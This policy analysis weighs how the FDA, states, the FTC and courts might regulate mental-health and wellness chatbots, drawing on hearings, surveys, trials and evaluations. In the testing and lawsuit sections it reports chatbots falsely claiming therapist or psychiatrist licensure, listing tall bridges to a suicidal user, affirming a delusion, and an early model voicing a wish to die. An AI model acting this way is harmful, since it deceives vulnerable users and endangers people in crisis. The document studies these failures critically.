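His precedent was the FDA's temporary pandemic policy for psychiatric software, which he said had sped up support "without any major adverse events". Aubrey Shick of the Society for Digital Mental Health, a nonprofit whose members include researchers and companies, also recommended it as a model for generative AI. The comparison offers limited reassurance because the policy predates the spread of therapy chatbots that write their own replies, and because the FDA would have found it harder to know which products to watch without registration.

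Hull wanted the FDA to extend its existing guidance and transparency expectations to generative wellness apps without reviewing the apps. He argued that the benefits of access outweigh any remaining risk, and that overly prescriptive rules for generative AI would stifle innovation and do little for public health.

Torous asked Hull how Slingshot distinguishes wellness from medical use, and what consent people need to understand the benefits and risks of each. Hull replied that users must above all know what they are getting. The app tells them it cannot diagnose them and that it supplements other care without replacing it. Hull thus explained how Slingshot informs its users, but said little about how a wellness conversation differs from a therapeutic one. His description of Ash as an addition to other care also sounds a lot like the FDA's description of the treatments it regulates.

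Other participants doubted that reminders do enough. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said people often ignore frequent alerts, though she was answering a question about patient dashboards. Tom Maddox, a cardiologist on the committee, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. He thought regulators might have to limit what non-human systems are allowed to do.

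### Why critics think the line fails

Diana Zuckerman, a clinical psychologist by training and president of the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit think tank, objected to the distinction between wellness and mental-health products. She argued that the products overlap because the problems they address overlap. Someone with poor coping skills, especially an adolescent, may suddenly need professional help to prevent "a dramatic downward spiral to suicidal thoughts and self-harm". On this view, an honestly labeled wellness app could still have users in crisis.

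The committee's doubt that AI could reliably detect suicidality is a serious problem for Hull's position, because an app has to recognize a crisis before it can refer someone to human help. Members raised that doubt about an over-the-counter diagnostic device, but a wellness app with no clinician watching needs much the same ability.

Zuckerman wanted randomized controlled trials for therapy devices and opposed over-the-counter sale for major depression. Questioning the FDA's hypothetical, she asked how confident anyone could be that a patient who had refused to see a human therapist would read and remember the warnings on a label. But she also said that the FDA lacks the staff to regulate every chatbot, which makes it hard to see how the agency could regulate much more broadly than it does now.

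Michael Abrams, a senior health researcher at the consumer group Public Citizen, wanted the FDA to put therapy chatbots in class III, the highest-risk class, by default. He called for large randomized trials and wanted makers to show, before selling a chatbot, how its model's behavior drifts over time. He said the FDA too often lets a product onto the market and promises to study the problems later. He also argued that children should not use autonomous therapy software for serious mental illness until it has proved safe and effective in adults, and perhaps not even then.

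Abrams also acknowledged that once the FDA has authorized a device, its maker can use that decision as a defense when injured consumers sue. His own proposal could make some lawsuits harder to win, because class III devices usually need premarket approval, and *Riegel v. Medtronic* bars many state-law claims over devices approved that way.

Sneha Dave, who directs Generation Patient, an organization for young adults with chronic conditions, argued that companion chatbots should count as medical devices whatever their makers claim. She cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% were regular users. She said one product was marketed as calming anxiety and helping with social anxiety, a recognized disorder.

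Dave raised a legal argument that doesn't depend on a claim about disease. The definition of a device also covers products intended to affect a function of the body, and she asked whether changing someone's emotions or behavior counts. If it does, a maker could still rely on the exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle. The argument looks stronger for a companion chatbot sold for romance, which doesn't fit that exclusion very naturally. She also proposed a new class of adaptive wellness tools with oversight based on risk.

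Agnew and Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, focused on general-purpose models. They showed a Character.AI persona that claimed to be a licensed trauma therapist. Ong described tests in which models played along with a simulated user who believed he was dead and listed tall bridges for one who seemed suicidal. Some therapy bots from app stores also performed poorly.

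Their recommendations were more cautious than Dave's. They wanted action against false claims of licensure, more transparency about how people use general-purpose models for therapy, and a study of whether existing device rules could apply to those models. They admitted that nobody knew how often harmful conversations occur, which is a large gap in the case for regulating the models as devices.

### Changing how the FDA reviews chatbots

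Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who disclosed a financial interest related to his team's therapy chatbot, Therabot, agreed that purpose-built products need scrutiny, as his team's early failures show. Their first model, trained on mental-health forums, replied in part, "I just want my life to be over," when a researcher typed that they felt depressed and struggled to get out of bed. A second model, trained on transcripts of therapy sessions, gave clinically appropriate answers only about one time in ten. The team eventually wrote its own training dialogues, and over 100 people spent more than 100,000 hours on the project.

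Jacobson complained that FDA review fits this work badly. The agency tends to authorize devices one disorder at a time, but many patients have several problems that reinforce each other, such as social anxiety that leads to heavy drinking. Models also improve within months, so a product could be obsolete by the time the FDA approves it. He proposed reviewing how an organization develops its products. Jeffrey Cooper, who runs a digital health company, pointed to an earlier FDA pilot, Pre-Cert, which had tried something similar by assessing companies' quality systems.

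He also warned of a "streetlight effect", in which regulators examine the developers who openly seek to treat patients while most people get support from products that make no such claim. Stricter review could then encourage companies to avoid clinical claims and perhaps clinical evidence. This is probably his strongest argument, because it holds even if the critics are right about the dangers. Rebecca Haigler, speaking for a group of behavioral-health investors, similarly asked for a quick, clear route through device review so that companies would not default to marketing their products for wellness.

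The FDA already has a partial solution for products that change quickly. In a predetermined change control plan, a maker describes future changes, their risks and how it will test them, and the agency can authorize the changes in advance. Gioia Guerrieri of the FDA asked how specific such a plan could be for generative AI. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist on the committee, asked how often clinicians should recheck a product that might change every week. Miguel Amador of Complear, a digital health company, suggested independent testing bodies. Zuckerman thought it was impossible to evaluate something that changes constantly.

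According to the FDA's minutes, Jacobson answered that developers should test their products continually while the agency audits the process. That would place a lot of trust in developers. When Melissa Clarkson, the committee's consumer representative, asked who would be accountable for harm, he said responsibility should fall mainly on developers if the tool caused the harm directly. Andrew Trister, chief medical and scientific officer at the health technology company Verily, replied that the organizations deploying a tool are usually liable at present.

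Trister proposed a scale for health chatbots modeled on the six levels of autonomy that engineers use for self-driving cars. It could run from wellness coaching to fully autonomous triage and diagnostic support, with standards for each level. The committee took up the idea and agreed that a common taxonomy of autonomy and impact would be an important first step. Autonomy alone would be a poor guide, since a consumer wellness chatbot already operates without a clinician. The scale would also have to reflect what the chatbot does and how much harm a mistake could cause.

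Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association urged policymakers to update the rules to address products that companies market for one purpose and people use for another. She also proposed a public list of the products the FDA has cleared and those operating under enforcement discretion, with an explanation of what enforcement discretion means and who decides it. The FDA could list the cleared products from its own records, but listing those under enforcement discretion would be much harder, because makers classify their own products and need not tell the agency.

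## Where the sides disagree and what the evidence shows

### Do a maker's claims show how people use its product?

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, 19.2% had asked a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI or Meta AI for help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A similar survey a year earlier found 13.1%. About as many (19.8%) had received counseling from a professional. Of those who used chatbots this way, 43% did so at least monthly and 63% had told nobody.

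KFF (2026), a health-policy organization, found that 16% of adults had used AI for mental-health information or advice in the past year, including 28% of those under 30. Use was 30% among the uninsured and 14% among the insured. Only 42% of the adults who had used AI this way later saw a mental-health professional, though that figure comes from 234 people and has a margin of error of eight points. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults at about the same time, found that 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 4% used them for companionship. KFF's 16% is probably higher because its question also covered looking up symptoms. Only 9% told KFF that they had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion.

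The figure of a million people a week talking to ChatGPT about suicide comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. These are worldwide estimates from a detection system designed to allow some false alarms, and OpenAI warned that they could change materially. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put the company's weekly users at more than a billion, which would mean at least 1.5 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent if the 0.15% rate had stayed the same.

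Defenders of the current approach can reply that intended use was never meant to measure what customers do. KFF found that 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine, and few people would call a search engine a medical device. This is a good argument for leaving ChatGPT outside device law, but it is weaker for an app built for emotional conversations, whose maker can expect users to bring up their depression. The surveys don't separate such apps from general-purpose chatbots, so they can't show how often a wellness app ends up delivering something like therapy.

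Independent clinicians could check whether the wellness label fits by reading a random sample of conversations from several wellness apps, with users' consent, and counting how many involve a diagnosed condition, a recognizable treatment technique or a crisis. If only a few percent did, the makers' descriptions of their apps would be roughly fair. If a third or a half did, the wellness label would be very hard to justify. The companies hold the records this study would need.

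### What the August 2026 discussion paper would reach

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about regulating generative AI devices (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). In it, the agency proposes judging risk along two axes. The first is what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and the second is the consequences of relying on a wrong output (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). A chatbot that explains what a panic attack is would rank low on the first axis, while one that tells a user to stop taking her antidepressants would rank higher on both.

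The FDA's announcement also describes a "competency assessment", a form of premarket testing loosely inspired by how physicians train. A device would first undergo benchmark tests, followed by clinical confirmation that it performs as intended.

None of this applies to a product that is not a device. Covington notes that the FDA did not say which generative functions are devices or which fall under enforcement discretion. A wellness chatbot's wrong reply to a suicidal user could be fatal, which would put the chatbot near the top of the second axis, but the FDA would have to establish that the chatbot was a device before using the grid. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA web page that introduces the paper, states that the paper proposes no policy change and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

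The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) addresses the wellness boundary most directly. The Chamber, a business federation, wants the FDA to decide whether each function is a device, taking account of the statutory exclusions, before it considers risk. It argues that the use of generative AI should not determine whether a function is a device, and that the FDA should not presume a tool is riskier because patients use it directly.

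The Chamber also warned that sharp lines in the grid would encourage makers to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". The concern is reasonable, but it applies at least as well to the line the Chamber wants to keep. A company that calls its chatbot a stress-management tool avoids premarket review entirely, which is a bigger benefit than moving to an adjacent category on the FDA's grid.

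The Chamber agreed with the FDA that if a device's output directs the user to do something, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. Slingshot AI's reminders about what its mental-health app Ash can't do may help users, but by the same logic they wouldn't change the kind of advice Ash gives.

Health-care providers were more concerned with who is responsible once a product is in use. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be accountable for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. That would help when a clinician prescribes a chatbot, but a person who downloads one on their own has no provider to share the responsibility.

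The FDA does not appear to have issued guidance or a proposed rule since comments closed on October 19. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the paper would "inform the development of future guidance". Covington suggests that guidance could take months or years, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance followed several years later.

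### Is the risk low?

The strongest evidence that a generative chatbot can help comes from a trial of Therabot, the Dartmouth chatbot whose early failures Jacobson described to the FDA's advisers. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues enrolled 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them four weeks with Therabot and put the other 104 on a waitlist.

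Among participants with depression, scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waitlist, measured on the PHQ-9, the 27-point questionnaire also used in the first Woebot trial. Four weeks later, the total falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026), a summary for clinicians, gives the evidence its top rating. That rating seems generous because the trial used the kind of waitlist control that the FDA's advisers distrusted.

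The trial is also weak evidence about unsupervised use. The researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and staff read the messages after participants and Therabot had sent them. In a chatbot group of about a hundred people, staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. A consumer service can't easily copy this arrangement. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages.

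Agnew and Ong's warnings to the FDA's advisers drew on a study they co-wrote, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o, several of Meta's Llama models and commercial therapy bots reply to messages that suggest delusions, suicidal thoughts and other serious symptoms. The therapy bots replied appropriately less than 60% of the time, compared with 93% for licensed therapists given the same messages.

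These results don't contradict the Therabot trial, because a chatbot could help most of its users and still respond dangerously to a few. Moore and colleagues chose difficult messages, so their failure rate is a poor guide to how often chatbots fail in ordinary conversations. Heinz and colleagues tested a purpose-built product on screened patients, using fine-tuned versions of older open models, so their results don't transfer to ChatGPT or a companion chatbot.

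Newer models have improved, at least on their makers' tests. OpenAI tested an October 2025 update to GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Automated grading rated 91% of its replies compliant with the company's standards, compared with 77% for the version released that August. In conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, compliance rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o counted 52% fewer undesired replies about suicide and self-harm.

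OpenAI wrote both the standards and the tests, and its clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. It also selected conversations that were likely to cause failures, so multiplying the remaining 9% by the million people a week who discuss suicide would not give a valid estimate. Still, a rise from 27% to 92% in about two months shows how much an update can change a chatbot that people already use. OpenAI did not need the FDA's permission for this update, and would not have needed it even if the update had made the model worse.

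Outside testers are less satisfied. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media rated the risk to teenagers "unacceptable" after testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others. The group found that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but could not safely handle the full range of mental health conditions. In October 2026 it tested ChatGPT for Teens and again called the risk unacceptable. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports failures in five key areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers findings from the same month about the alerts that should reach a teenager's parents. Common Sense Media is an advocacy group for children, and tests like these are meant to find failures, not to measure how often they happen.

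In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark built with more than 80 licensed experts. It covers everyday stress and relationship problems as well as emergencies, which OpenAI says were the focus of most earlier tests. Other researchers can run it, so they could use it to compare different companies' models on the same conversations. But a benchmark only grades replies, and can't show what happened to the person who received them.

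This evidence doesn't prove that unsupervised chatbots are low-risk. The chance of serious harm in any one conversation is probably small, but with so many users in crisis, even a small failure rate could affect a lot of people. That rate is unknown, and the lawsuits over suicides don't establish it, because they are allegations about particular deaths, and some users in crisis would have died without using a chatbot.

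A more decisive trial would compare a current model with another active form of help, not a waitlist, and would include people with a history of suicidal thoughts. Staff would still read the messages and intervene, but they would first record whether the chatbot's automatic safeguards had caught the problem. If the safeguards caught nearly every problem, the case for selling such products without a clinician would be much stronger. To measure rare outcomes such as suicide attempts, researchers would probably need to link usage records to health records for a very large number of people.

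### Does review protect users or remove the more careful products?

Woebot's founder blamed its closure partly on the cost of authorization, which fits Jacobson's argument that stricter review could drive out the more careful developers. But a single closure is weak evidence, because nobody knows whether Woebot Health would have survived under lighter rules while free general-purpose chatbots competed for the same users. Nobody knows where Woebot's users went afterwards either, and the argument depends on their having moved to something less safe.

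The cost of FDA authorization appears to be only part of the problem. Pear Therapeutics won authorization for reSET and Somryst but filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. Its chief executive blamed insurers that would not pay for the products. A developer that expects little revenue after authorization has good reason to avoid the process even if the FDA makes it cheaper.

Payment has since improved somewhat. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* reports that Medicare has set billing codes and rates for digital mental-health treatment. The codes apply only to devices the FDA has cleared or authorized, which gives companies a reason to seek review instead of calling their apps wellness products. Some companies still consider review worthwhile. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page from the app maker Veisund, reports that the FDA cleared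 Motivista, a prescription program for some symptoms of schizophrenia, on July 30, 2026. However, Motivista is not a conversational AI, so its maker did not have to test generated replies.

It is equally hard to show that FDA review has protected anyone from a bad therapy chatbot. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in a *Science & Tech Spotlight* published on November 20, 2026, that the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care. That leaves no group of reviewed chatbots to compare with the rest on safety.

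Therabot's history offers indirect support for review. Jacobson's team tested its early models and discarded them. A less careful company could have put the same models into a stress-management app without showing the test results to anyone. A requirement to submit safety tests would mean little more than paperwork for a team like Jacobson's, but it would make a large difference to that company. This only works if the requirement covers both. If it applies only to companies that call their product "treatment", the critics of review are right that it gives companies an incentive to avoid the word.

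The FDA's discussion paper contains two ideas that might reduce the burden. Covington reports that the agency asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This is risky in mental health, because the monitoring would detect some failures only after they had hurt someone. The agency also suggested that suppliers of language models could voluntarily file technical information with the FDA, which makers of finished devices could then cite. A small company then wouldn't have to document a model it didn't build.

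TEMPO could provide better evidence than Woebot's closure. If most participants submit marketing applications, cost is probably not an overwhelming obstacle for well-prepared companies. If they instead collect data and then return to wellness claims, the critics' account will be much more convincing. It would also help to know whether companies that drop medical claims keep their crisis checks and clinical staff, because the argument about losing careful products holds only if they don't.

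### Do other authorities fill the gap?

States have moved fastest. Steptoe reports that Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025 and Rhode Island followed in June 2026. By November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also listed Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Tennessee and Vermont. The *Supplementary Report* (Virginia Division of Legislative Services, 2026) counts about 100 chatbot bills introduced nationwide in 2026, 16 of which became law.

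Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. Unlike the FDA, Illinois doesn't have to decide whether the software is a medical device, and a maker can't satisfy the law by proving its chatbot works.

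However, the Illinois law exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. This brings back much of the original problem, because a company can again argue that its product isn't therapy. ChatGPT looks fairly safe under that wording, since OpenAI doesn't sell it as a therapist.

Slingshot AI did not rely on the exemption. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash got a message urging them to write to their legislators. The company complained that the state had banned apps like Ash but left the chatbots it meant to control unregulated and free to cause harm. Slingshot has an obvious interest in saying so, but it could be right. If Illinois residents who would have used Ash now take the same problems to ChatGPT, the ban has moved them from a product with a narrow purpose and some mental-health safeguards to a general-purpose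 one.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act on companion chatbots whether or not they are medical devices. Steptoe notes that the FTC has sent compulsory orders to seven companies whose chatbots act as companions. The orders, issued in September 2025 to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, require them to explain, among other things, how they test for harm to children and monitor it after release. In the orders, the FTC doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law or require any product changes. Their main value may be the companies' answers, which could include internal usage and safety data that outside researchers lack. Several states have separately subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

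Pennsylvania relied on an older kind of law when it sued Character.AI in May 2026 for the unauthorized practice of medicine. It alleged that the company's bots posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid license number. This theory depends on what the chatbot tells a user in conversation, while the FDA has mostly looked at how the maker markets its product. A court could therefore hold Character.AI responsible even if every advertisement described the product as entertainment. But the law might not cover a chatbot that gives the same advice without claiming to be a psychiatrist.

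The private lawsuits reach furthest into general-purpose products. About a dozen product-liability cases over suicides and other mental-health harms linked to ChatGPT are before the San Francisco Superior Court as a single proceeding, Steptoe reports. The plaintiffs don't need to prove that OpenAI intended ChatGPT as a treatment. They can argue that its design was defective or its warnings inadequate, and they may obtain internal documents that no regulator has published. But a court acts after someone has been hurt, and the plaintiffs must prove that the chatbot caused the harm. A verdict might lead companies to improve their safeguards, but it wouldn't establish what level of safety is enough.

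The state bans block some products outright, but none of these authorities requires evidence of safety and benefit before sale, as FDA review does. Together they put real pressure on companies the FDA has left alone, especially over children and false credentials. They put much less pressure on a company whose wellness app for adults isn't presented as a therapist and doesn't work very well. Researchers could test the state approach by comparing Illinois with similar states that have no ban. They could measure which chatbots people use for mental health, how many people see a professional, and how often they end up in emergency care.
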